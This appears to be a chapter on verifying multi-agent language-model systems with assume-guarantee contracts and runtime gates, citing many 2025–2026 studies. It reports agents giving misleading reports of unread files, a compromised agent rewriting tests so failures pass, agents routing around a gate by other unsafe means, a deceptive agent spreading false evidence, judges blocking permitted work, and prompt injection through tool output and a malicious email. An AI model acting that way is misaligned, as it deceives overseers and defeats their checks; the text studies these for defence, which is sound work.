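A *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly sends a language model its task, the messages so far and the results of earlier actions, then carries out whatever action the model's reply specifies. Developers often connect several agents, such as one that writes code and one that reviews it, and the agents then rely on one another's reports. The circular rules justify this reliance only under certain conditions, some of which depend on how the model behaves and others on the ordinary software that passes messages between the agents.

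### An author and a reviewer

Suppose two agents are working on a patch (a proposed change to a program's code). The author agent marks the patch "tested" if the reviewer agent has approved it, and the reviewer approves it if the author has marked it "tested". An engineer who saw both instructions would notice that they are circular, but different people may write them. One person may tell the author agent that approved patches have already passed their tests, while another tells the reviewer agent the same about patches marked "tested".

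The author guarantees never to mark a patch "tested" unless it has passed its tests, assuming that the reviewer never approves a patch that hasn't. The reviewer's guarantee is the same with the roles swapped. Suppose that no test ever runs, and that a mark stays in place once an agent has made it. The outcome then depends on the timing and on the marks at the start:

| | Mark | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
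|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, no marks at the start | "tested" | no | no | no | no |
| | approved | no | no | no | no |
| Reliance within the same round | "tested" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| | approved | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Delay, one stale approval | "tested" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| | approved | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If each agent needs the other's mark from an earlier round and there are no marks at the start, neither agent ever approves or marks anything. They therefore record nothing false, just as the copying processes that start at 0 never reach 1, but they also never approve a correct patch.

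If the agents answer in the same round, each may assume what the other will answer. The author marks the patch because it expects an approval, and the reviewer approves the patch because it expects the mark. The patch is then marked and approved although no test has run. Both assumptions turn out to be correct, so an agent that later checks its assumption against the record finds nothing wrong.

The stale approval is for a version of the patch that passed its tests before the author changed the code. The author sees this approval and marks the new version "tested". From then on, the author and the reviewer each rely on the other's mark. If somebody deletes the approval in round 2, the reviewer restores it in round 3 because of the author's mark, so a cleanup has to remove both marks at once.

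A test result that depends on neither agent fixes the arrangement. A test runner, an ordinary program, runs the tests on the current version of the patch and records the result with that version's identifier. Neither agent can write to this record. The author marks a version "tested" only if the runner has recorded a pass for it, and the reviewer approves a version only if it has the author's mark. If the tests pass in round 1, the author marks the version in round 2 and the reviewer approves it in round 3. If the tests fail, the version is neither marked nor approved. The author no longer relies on the reviewer, so the proof is a one-way chain from the runner to the author to the reviewer.

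### Breaches that show in the record

The first-violation argument works only if every breach of a guarantee happens at a definite step. For agents, the record consists of messages, files and *tool calls*, which are actions an agent asks other software to perform. "No version has the mark unless the runner recorded a pass" meets the condition because a single entry in the record can refute it, but "The reviewer understood the patch" does not. "The reviewer opened every file in the patch" meets it only if the record includes the reviewer's tool calls.

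An agent's own report is a poor substitute for those tool calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to read a set of required files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The claims of completeness were contradicted by the agent's context, the text that the model had received and produced. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs that touched every file. A partner agent that reads only the final message would therefore miss the breach, which is visible in the full record.

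A breach can also become harder to detect as work passes from stage to stage. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar inserted false statements at the first stage of pipelines in which no stage checks what it receives. A false figure became part of a calculation, then a narrative, and finally a conclusion that an editing agent had approved. The measured escape probability rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between stages to 48.3% at the second. The guarantee failed at a specific step, but someone who inspects only the finished text may be unable to tell which one.

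Researchers who classify failures have found the same lack of checking. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, groups multi-agent failures into faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in verification. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the taxonomy to cases where several agents jointly estimate a probability. In one case, the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident estimate without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

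MAST comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that each keep a private state. Some failures occur in both settings, such as delegating a task and then ignoring the result, but others have no counterpart in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. When states are private, the only evidence of a breach may be in a record that the relying agent cannot read.

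Someone also has to state the guarantee precisely enough for a program to recognise a breach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8–34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A check based on a wrong translation may pass even though the agent breaks the intended guarantee.

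### Guarantees that do not add up to the goal

Some breaches appear only when the outputs of several agents are compared. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four agents, each for a different sector, estimated the probability that the largest IPO of a US AI start-up in 2026 would come from that sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. Each estimate was possible on its own, but together they added up to 2.50.

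Kotawala measures the failure by the distance from the combined answers to the nearest set of answers that satisfies the laws of probability. In the example, the total is too high by 1.5. Subtracting 0.375 from each of the four numbers corrects the total, provided none becomes negative, and the distance is then √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75.

Suppose each question belongs to one agent and the system only collects the answers. Kotawala proves that the combined answers of consistent agents are guaranteed to be consistent if and only if no constraint links the questions of different agents. A constraint that links them forbids some combination of answers that the agents are separately free to give.

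Kotawala tested how often this happens with 1,876 sets of logically related questions. For each set, Kotawala first adjusted each of four models' answers to make them consistent, then took the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. The combined answers were inconsistent in 94% of the sets that listed mutually exclusive outcomes and in 66% of those that paired a statement with its negation. The figures were 43% for "A or B" and 33% for "A and B".

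Stronger models reduced the size of the errors more than their number. On the sets of exclusive outcomes, a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent answers in 97.8% of 268 cases, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Any deviation above zero counted as inconsistent, and the distance exceeded 0.05 in only 43.3% of cases.

Telling the agents about the constraint reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. In 20 sets, Kotawala showed each agent the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other agents' first answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, and 16 sets improved, but none became fully consistent. A short calculation can remove the inconsistency completely if someone supplies the constraint explicitly.

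None of the agents in the main experiment relied on another, so the results do not test circular reasoning. They concern whether the separate guarantees together imply the goal, which is the Composition Theorem's full-guarantee hypothesis. If that hypothesis is false, agents can keep all their guarantees and still miss the goal, even if the circular part of the proof is sound.

### Relying only on what has already happened

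A language model's reply can depend only on text that exists before the model produces the reply. If the software delivers each message before the next agent starts, this order automatically provides the delay between agents. But the content of a reply can still rely on something that hasn't happened. For example, an author agent might write "tested, pending the reviewer's approval this round" before it has received any message from that round, so its claim depends on a message the reviewer hasn't sent yet.

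When agents act at the same time, they may have to guess what the others are doing. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies this with the Dining Philosophers, a standard problem about shared resources. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step it can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If all five start by grabbing the left fork, each holds one fork and nobody can eat.

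They ran each model 20 or 30 times under each arrangement, with no messages between the agents. These are the percentages of runs that ended in deadlock:

| | All agents act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

Acting simultaneously does not in itself violate the delay condition, because each agent reads only the state left by the previous step. But whether an agent should grab a fork depends on what its neighbours do in the same step. When agents took turns instead, three of the five models no longer deadlocked, since each agent could see the forks its neighbours had already taken.

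The table includes too few runs to rank the models firmly or to distinguish GPT-5.2's rate statistically from that of random actions. Newer models may also behave differently. The benchmark defines deadlock broadly. It counts a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still release its fork. It also counts a run as deadlocked if the agents have not all eaten enough by step 30.

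Messages helped only when the agents had time to settle on a plan. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate at 87%, close to the original 90%. Three rounds reduced it to 0% and five rounds to 5%. In the three-round version, the agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, so an agent that treated a neighbour's announcement as an action already taken would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Announcements made in the last round may have been more reliable, because agents could change their plans between rounds.

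Many systems avoid waiting by dividing a task into a graph of subtasks and running several at once. According to *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025), these systems assume that each subtask's output is reliable and that it is independent of the other subtasks once the outputs it directly depends on are known. Both assumptions often fail in practice because the system has no access to the correct answers while it runs.

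Their alternative, SeqCV, comes close to the delayed premise of a circular proof. It runs the subtasks one after another and bases each on all the responses it has already accepted. After every short stretch of text, it checks whether several different language models consistently support what was added. If they don't, it discards that text and divides the subtask into smaller ones. Yao and colleagues report accuracy up to 30% higher than existing agent systems. SeqCV changes both the order of the work and the amount of checking, so we can't tell from this figure how much the delay contributes. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than a test result, since different models often fail on the same tasks.

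### A starting state with nothing false in it

Both guarantees must hold before the induction begins. For conventional software, this may require a few variables to start at 0. An agent's starting state can also include saved memories, summaries of earlier work, retrieved documents, and labels left by other agents. A false statement in any of these can have the same effect as the stale approval.

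A false statement may persist after its source is removed. In the experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent held part of the evidence about a fact, and honest agents could work out the fact by pooling what they knew. One deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence seriously disrupted this. Honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the deceiver had left, just as the reviewer restores a deleted approval from the author's mark. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but it left the group generally uncertain instead of leading it to the correct answer.

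The paper recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition. In the author and reviewer example, the runner's record is first-hand evidence, while each agent's mark only repeats what the agent found elsewhere. Two marks may therefore look like two confirmations even though neither is based on a test.

Even first-hand evidence can be out of date. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol in which agents attach log entries to their claims as evidence. A separate service that the agents cannot control logs their actions, so a receiving agent can check a claim such as "the tests passed" against the attached entries. Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages based on real runs, 712 of them deliberately false. It accepted 10 of the false messages. In all 10 cases, the tests had passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass.

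These ten messages reproduce the stale mark almost exactly. The log entry is genuine, but it shows only that the tests passed at some point. The runner in the repaired example avoids this problem by recording which version it tested, if the author compares that version with the current one.

Ghosh also reports that A2A, a standard Google introduced for communication between agents, accepts all 712 false messages. A2A can help establish who sent a message but offers no way to check what the sender claims to have done. The figure therefore describes the protocol and does not measure how often a language model would believe a false message. Ghosh designed both the new protocol and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

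### A guarantee kept for every permitted input

The premise about the reviewer covers every history in which the author has kept its guarantee so far. A proof about conventional code can cover all of these histories, but engineers can normally test a language model on only a sample of them. An agent that breaks its guarantee on 0.1% of inputs still has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 randomly chosen tests, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

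An agent's partners may send it inputs unlike those in its tests, as happened with the component that failed on empty fields. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) measured how often honest agents accept fabricated claims. When asked directly, the agents accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims, depending on the model. After they had repeatedly exchanged messages in a network, the acceptance rate was between 33.7% and 96.0%. In many cases, every honest agent eventually accepted the claim.

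The agents in the network also had access to web evidence and a memory, so the messages may not explain the whole increase. Still, testing a single agent in isolation could mislead an engineer, who might conclude that it rejects at least nine in ten fabricated claims and then place it in a network where it accepts most of them.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. It warns that agents that are each safe may be unsafe together, even when one organisation controls them all and gives them compatible objectives. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations of the whole system and gradually increasing the harm that a failure could cause. Staged testing brings the test inputs closer to the real ones,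 but it still covers only a sample.

Small changes to an agent's instructions can also matter a great deal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave Gemini 2.5 Flash several versions of its instructions for the fork problem, with all the agents acting at once:

| Instructions | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| List of possible actions, with no stated goal | 100% |
| Goal stated in neutral terms | 90% |
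| Added advice to reason about what the others will do | 5% |
| Added rule about which fork to take first | 0% |

An extra paragraph lowered the rate from 90% to 0%, so a guarantee tested under one set of instructions may not hold after an apparently harmless edit. The 0% comes from only 20 runs, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 16%.

### Lapsing early because the other will fail

The specification "E implies M" lets a component break its guarantee M before its environment breaks the assumption E. Abadi and Lamport considered this harmless because a component cannot know that its environment will fail. A language-model agent may at least be able to make a good guess about whether its environment will fail.

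Suppose the reviewer guarantees to open every file before it approves a patch, on the assumption that the author never merges untested code into the main program. The conversation contains three complaints about untested merges, so the reviewer predicts another one. It approves the patch in round 3 without opening the files, and the author merges untested code in round 5. The reviewer has satisfied "E implies M", because the author eventually broke the assumption, but it has violated E +▷ M, because it broke its guarantee two rounds earlier.

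Abadi and Lamport's argument covers only implementations that are correct in every environment. It doesn't cover an agent that gambles in this way, because that agent would be incorrect if the author behaved well.

The available experiments do not isolate this behaviour, but they show one part of it. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari advised agents to reason about what the others would do, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 5%, so the advice evidently changed how the agents acted. The agents that announced one action and took another are weaker evidence, since an agent might change its plan for many reasons.

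An engineer can detect early lapses by using the form E +▷ M and recording when each event happened. The engineer can then check whether the reviewer's guarantee failed before the author's did, without having to work out what the model predicted.

### Some measure of progress

The author and reviewer that start with no marks never record anything false, but they also never finish. To prove that a system finishes, an engineer needs something that moves steadily towards completion, such as the deadlines or progress credits used for conventional programs. For agents, this might be the number of unread files or unresolved review comments.

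Taking turns does not provide this by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of its turn-based runs with the forks, mostly because it waited too much. It chose to wait in about 36% of its actions in deadlocked runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in that model's successful runs. In the runs that reached the time limit, no agent ever held two forks, and none released the one it had.

The rule about which fork to take first does give a reason to expect progress. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left. If all the agents follow this rule, they cannot reach the usual deadlock, in which every agent holds the fork on the same side and waits for the other. Agents given the rule ate about five times as many meals per step as those given neutral instructions (0.733 compared with 0.146). The argument for the rule comes from the theory of concurrent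 programs, and the experiment tests only whether the model follows the rule.

A limit on the number of rounds is easier to add but proves less. A ten-round limit guarantees that the author and reviewer will stop, but they may stop with a correct patch still waiting for approval. A count of unresolved comments is more useful if each round must resolve at least one and add none. A reviewer that keeps finding new objections would break this requirement, and anyone checking the record could see when it happened.

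### Turn-based agents with checkable outputs

Despite these problems, some arrangements of agents meet several of the conditions whatever model they use. For example, ordinary software can run the conversation between the repaired author and reviewer. The software adds each message to the record before it calls the next agent, so an agent can see only earlier messages. It starts each new version of the patch with no marks. If an agent replies with nonsense, the software records the reply and gives the other agent its turn, so the system can always take a next step.

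The main guarantee, that no version has an approval without a recorded pass, is a safety property that a program can check. Programs can also check many similar facts in software development, such as whether the code compiles, whether an agent opened a file, or which lines a patch changes. These checks can be quick. In Ghosh's tests, checking a message took about a millisecond. The protocol rejected 626 of the 712 false messages and flagged another 76 as unproven. All 72 claims supported only by the sending agent's own report remained unproven.

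The agents might still not follow their instructions. The author might mark a version "tested" without reading the runner's record, and the frequency of misleading reports about unread files suggests that engineers should not assume this is rare. The bound for probabilistic guarantees would apply only if engineers could show that this happens with probability at most e per turn after any history. In this arrangement, however, a program can detect the breach immediately, so a gate could block the mark before the reviewer relies on it.

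The same induction needs a first violation to start from, so it does not extend to work where no program can identify one. For example, if one agent summarises a set of documents and another judges whether the summary is fair, the software can make them take turns and start with an empty record, but no program can identify the step at which the summary became unfair.

Even a test result needs protection if it is to depend on neither agent. Ghosh's analysis of possible attacks assumes that a compromised agent can write to any file it has access to, including the test runner's configuration. An author agent with that access could make failing tests pass by changing the configuration or rewriting the tests. The runner would then correctly record a pass, but the result would again depend on the author agent.

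## Enforcing the conditions from outside the model

Engineers cannot prove that a language model will keep a guarantee after every possible history. But the model only proposes actions, and ordinary software carries them out. A *gate* is a program that checks each proposed action against the record so far and blocks any that would break a guarantee. Engineers then have to prove the premise about the gate instead of the model.

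### What a gate requires

Suppose a component guarantees a safety property P that only its own actions can break. The gate lets an action through only if the record, with that action added, still satisfies P. If P holds at the start and the gate works correctly, P holds after every later action, even if an attacker controls the model. In the probabilistic bound, e is then 0 for this guarantee. Showing that the gate works is an ordinary verification problem about a fairly small program.

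One gate can rely on another. For example, a refund agent's gate might allow a refund only if a second agent has recorded an approval, while the second agent's gate blocks any approval without a receipt. The approval is already recorded when the first gate checks for it, so the first gate relies on what the second gate did at an earlier step.

The gate must determine from the record and the proposed action whether the action would break P. This can be difficult if the action's result depends on the outside world. To enforce a budget, for instance, a gate needs an upper bound on the fee a bank could add to a payment.

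Every action that could break P must also pass through the gate. A gate that checks only tool calls can't stop an agent from revealing a password in a written reply.

Finally, the component must always have a permitted action left to remain non-blocking. Designers can often meet this condition by letting the agent wait or hand the task to a person at any time. But waiting is not always safe. A car that is gaining on the car ahead may hit it if it does nothing, so its gate has to predict the collision and intervene while braking still helps.

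Separate gates can also let agents exceed a shared budget if the agents act at the same time. Suppose two agents share a budget of €100, of which they have spent €60, and each proposes a payment of €30. Each gate calculates a new total of €90 and allows its payment, which brings the actual total to €120. Processing the payments one at a time would prevent this. Limiting each agent to half of the remaining €40 would also prevent it, but then both gates would reject a €30 payment even though the budget has room for one.

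### Certifying all the obligations at once

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of agents that learn by trial and error to increase a reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call a gate a *shield*. Here, each agent's shield gives it a *mask*, the set of actions it may choose from in the current state.

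In the simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns the most if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

| | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central shield | depends on agent 2 | depends on agent 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Separate masks, no obligations | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
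| Agent 2 is obliged to choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |

Without obligations, each agent's mask must be safe whatever the other does, which rules out the best outcome. A central shield allows that outcome but has to control both agents during the run. An obligation on agent 2 allows the same outcome without central control.

A *contract* gives every agent one obligation, which is a safety property. Each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations, so the reliance is circular. A program checks the contract before training starts:

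1. It checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety goal.
2. It turns each obligation into a *monitor*, a small state machine that enters a bad state as soon as the record violates the obligation.
3. It lists every combination of a state of the environment with states of all the monitors.
4. It removes the combinations in which a monitor is in a bad state. It also removes a combination if there is no way to give every agent a non-empty mask so that all the joint actions the masks permit lead only to combinations still on the list.
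5. It repeats step 4 until the list stops shrinking.
6. It accepts the contract if the starting combination is still on the list, and then fixes a mask for each agent in every remaining combination.

Repeating the removal gives the car the look-ahead it needed. The first round removes the states in which two cars have collided. The second removes the collision-free states in which no choice of masks can rule out a collision at the next step, and each later round extends this by one step. The final list is a greatest fixed point, like the set of behaviours in which x is always 0, and the program reaches it from above.

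The proof of soundness is by induction over time. The system starts in a combination on the list, and every joint action the masks permit leads to a combination on the list. Therefore no monitor ever enters a bad state, so every obligation holds and the team's goal follows. Every mask is non-empty, so no agent gets stuck.

In the two-agent example, agent 1 relies on what agent 2 does in the current step, which is normally unsound in a circular proof. It is sound here because the program has already fixed both masks and checked every joint action they permit, so neither agent has to rely on a prediction about the other.

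The program examines the whole system, so the proof does not avoid state explosion, even though the agents can act separately during a run. Each agent must also be able to work out its current mask from its own observations.

### Six environments with small neural networks

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. A search program generated candidate contracts from a given vocabulary of conditions and kept those that passed the check:

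| Environment | Safety goal | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Can ordinary separate masks enforce the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | cars keep a safe distance | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Railway | trains never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Foraging | no agent fails in an attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Grid routing | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
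| Warehouse | robots make way for those carrying requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure plates | a runner can always go back through the doors until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 | no |

In the pressure-plate environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through. The runner cannot keep its way back open alone, so a mask that accounts for every possible move by the holders must keep the runner away from the doors. The certified contract obliges each holder to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal. Similarly, in grid routing, the owner of a reserved route cannot remove another agent from it, so the contract must require the other agent to stay off.

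During training, a selection procedure tries the certified contracts and favours those that have recently earned more reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the induction starts again each time. In the three environments where ordinary separate masks can enforce the goal, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those masks, and approached the reward of a centrally controlled team. Each result comes from three training runs.

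These experiments measure how much reward the masks leave available. Safety follows from the proof if the finite model of the environment is accurate. People also supplied the vocabulary. For the pressure plates, it already included the condition that a holder has not abandoned its plate.

The agents trained with contracts are small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they choose among three to six actions. None of the agents is a language model, which could write any text and call tools whose possible results cannot all be listed. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, considers shields of this kind infeasible for language-model agents because the shields need a formal model of the environment. A gate that only compares each action with the record doesn't need such a model, but it may detect too late that no good action remains.

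### Rules about tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a gate of this simpler kind. It checks tool calls and their results against rules in temporal logic, such as "no refund before an approval, and no refund above $42". If an agent with an approval proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs and tells the agent why.

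Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. After every event, ContrAgent gives the contract one of three verdicts:

- **IDLE:** the assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has failed beyond repair.

Suppose that an agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service always supplies valid authorisations. In a recorded run, the agent exceeds the limit at step 3, and the service supplies an invalid authorisation at step 5. The definitions give these verdicts:

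| | step 2 | step 3 | step 4 | step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | holds | holds | holds | has failed |
| Guarantee | holds | has failed | has failed | has failed |
| Verdict | ACTIVE | FAIL | FAIL | IDLE |

The final verdict is IDLE even though the agent broke its guarantee first, so the verdict has the same weakness as "E implies M". An engineer can recover the order of the failures from the verdicts at each step. But if both sides fail at the same step, the verdict is IDLE, whereas E +▷ M would require the guarantee to hold for one more step.

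In live use, ContrAgent intervenes at the first verdict other than ACTIVE, so it would have blocked the refund at step 3. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption from the agent, but this does not undo anything the tool has already done.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service tasks from seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some tasks were permitted under the written policy and others were forbidden:

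| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the policy | 91% | 32% | – |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Switching to a weaker model cut the share of forbidden tasks blocked from 94% to 45% when the policy was only in the instructions, but the share stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. This is good evidence that a gate can make safety independent of the model. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, so usefulness still depended on the model.

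A gate enforces only the rules that someone has written. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from the same benchmark, the contracts detected about 75% of them, and most of the rest were cases the contracts did not cover.

Another test used recorded attacks in which text hidden in a tool's output tried to redirect the agent. ContrAgent reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the successful attacks that remained, the agent made no malicious tool call, so a gate on tool calls could not have stopped them. Some of these attacks worked through the agent's written reply.

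For each agent, ContrAgent treats all the others as part of the environment. It also checks whether a set of contracts can all hold together, which finds contradictory rules but does not justify letting the agents rely on each other. The two copying processes would pass this check if each assumed that the other's variable eventually equals 1 and guaranteed the same of its own, because both variables can reach 1 in some behaviour. Xiao and colleagues leave methods for combining several agents' contracts to future work.

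### Contracts that pass guarantees down a chain

Bhardwaj's framework does include a rule for combining agents. Its contracts distinguish *hard constraints*, which must hold at every step, from *soft constraints*, which an agent may break briefly if it recovers. An agent meets a contract with parameters p, δ and k under two conditions:

- With probability at least p, all hard constraints hold throughout the session.
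- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints being met drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps.

The limit k turns "the agent eventually recovers" into a safety property, like the deadlines for network routes. It also means that a partner cannot rely on a soft constraint holding at every step. If an agent may write a report in the wrong format for three steps, any agent that reads the report during those steps must be able to handle the wrong format.

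The composition rule covers agents that work one after another. If agent A hands over to agent B, the rule has four conditions:

- A's output is of a type that B accepts.
- A's guarantees, together with a condition on the handover, imply everything B assumes at the start.
- B's rules do not forbid any action that A's rules allow.
- B's assumptions still hold if A has had to recover from a breach.

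This is the one-way chain rule with two additions for organisational rules and recovery. It does not let A rely on B.

Bhardwaj also calculates how reliability falls along a chain. If five agents each succeed with probability 0.95 and four handovers each succeed with probability 0.98, the whole chain succeeds with probability of about 0.71. This assumes that once an agent has received a good input, its success does not depend on what happened inside the previous agent. Without that assumption, adding the failure probabilities gives a lower bound on the chain's success probability of 1 − (5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.02) = 0.67.

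In tests with seven models, compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. The accompanying software therefore did not prevent every breach, and a proof that assumed these constraints always hold would be mistaken.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a chain of checks for a single agent. They argue that one gate cannot check everything because some of the necessary information arrives only later. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver has told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

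1. The *user layer* checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a visit during a rest period.
2. The *operational layer* checks whether the robot is certified to act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
3. The *functional layer* controls the robot's movements, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

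Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. A lower layer can report a problem that makes the user layer revise the plan, but the proof still runs in one direction. As in the step-by-step bound, multiplying the conditional success rates gives the probability that all three guarantees hold. If only the three separate rates are known, their sum minus 2 is a lower bound on that probability.

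Bensalem and colleagues try to improve this bound by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but the formula as printed is wrong. If the three layers only ever fail together, with probability 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, but the true probability of safety is 0.9. The mistake matters most when the layers share a language model.

The proposal is a position paper and does not test a working system. It leaves multi-agent systems as an open problem, but suggests another layer that would trace the instructions in agents' messages back to an authorised person.

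### Making the agent prove that an action is safe

A gate with fixed rules needs someone to work out in advance which actions are safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply, with each tool call, a formal proof that the call keeps the contract, whatever the tool returns and whatever the state of things the agent cannot see. A program called the Airlock works out the statement that needs proof, checks the agent's proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which may take a long search.

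The example contract is between a family and a travel agency's agent. The trip may cost at most €2,000 including fees, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, following a malicious email, it tries to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects both calls because no valid proof exists for either, so it does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

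Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout a session for any agent, including a hostile one. The result depends on the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool can do all being correct. If the description of the booking tool omits a fee, the agent could prove that a booking stays within the budget when it does not.

The construction covers one agent under one contract. The five approaches compare as follows:

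| | What it checks | When | What an agent may assume about other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-based shielding | joint actions in a finite model | before training, with masks applied at every step | that all the others meet their obligations |
| ContrAgent | tool calls and results | before each call, or on a recorded run | conditions on its environment, with no rule for proving them from other agents' contracts |
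| Agent Behavioral Contracts | hard and soft constraints | at each action | the guarantees of agents earlier in a chain |
| Three-layer proposal | plan, surroundings and movement | in three stages | not covered |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | a proof for each tool call | before each call | not covered |

Only contract-based shielding justifies reliance in both directions, and it requires a finite model that language-model agents usually lack. The review by Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short periods. No approach in the review was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning of the rules and keeping the agent useful.

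### Safe agents that do not finish

A gate that stops bad actions cannot make the model propose good ones. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a very cautious layer could block every action and still meet its safety guarantee.

ContrAgent can require a particular next action by rejecting all others. For a looser requirement, such as sending a confirmation at some point after a refund, it can only remind the agent at the end of the session and record a failure if the agent never sends it. Xiao and colleagues also found that completion of healthcare tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after ContrAgent blocked a call.

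Dantas and colleagues describe a more severe case, which they call the *verifier tax*. A gate on agents that carry out transactions blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often found other unsafe ways to reach the same end. The finding comes from a single study, and Xiao and colleagues' much better results show that the effect on task completion varies widely. Any test of a gate should therefore count both the actions it blocks and the tasks that agents finish safely.

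Proof-Carrying Contracts specify what happens to the money if a task is unfinished. The Airlock holds a €300 payment and releases it to the travel agency only if the agency's agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. After 30 days without such a proof, the Airlock refunds the family. This deadline guarantees that the contract ends, but the family may still have no trip.

### Guarantees that need judgement

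An ordinary program can check that every quotation in a summary appears in the original document, but not that the summary is faithful to it. A developer can ask a second language model to judge faithfulness, but the premise is then about a model's behavior again, and both models may make the same mistakes.

Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service test, the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks when a second model judged every call, mostly because that model blocked too many of them.

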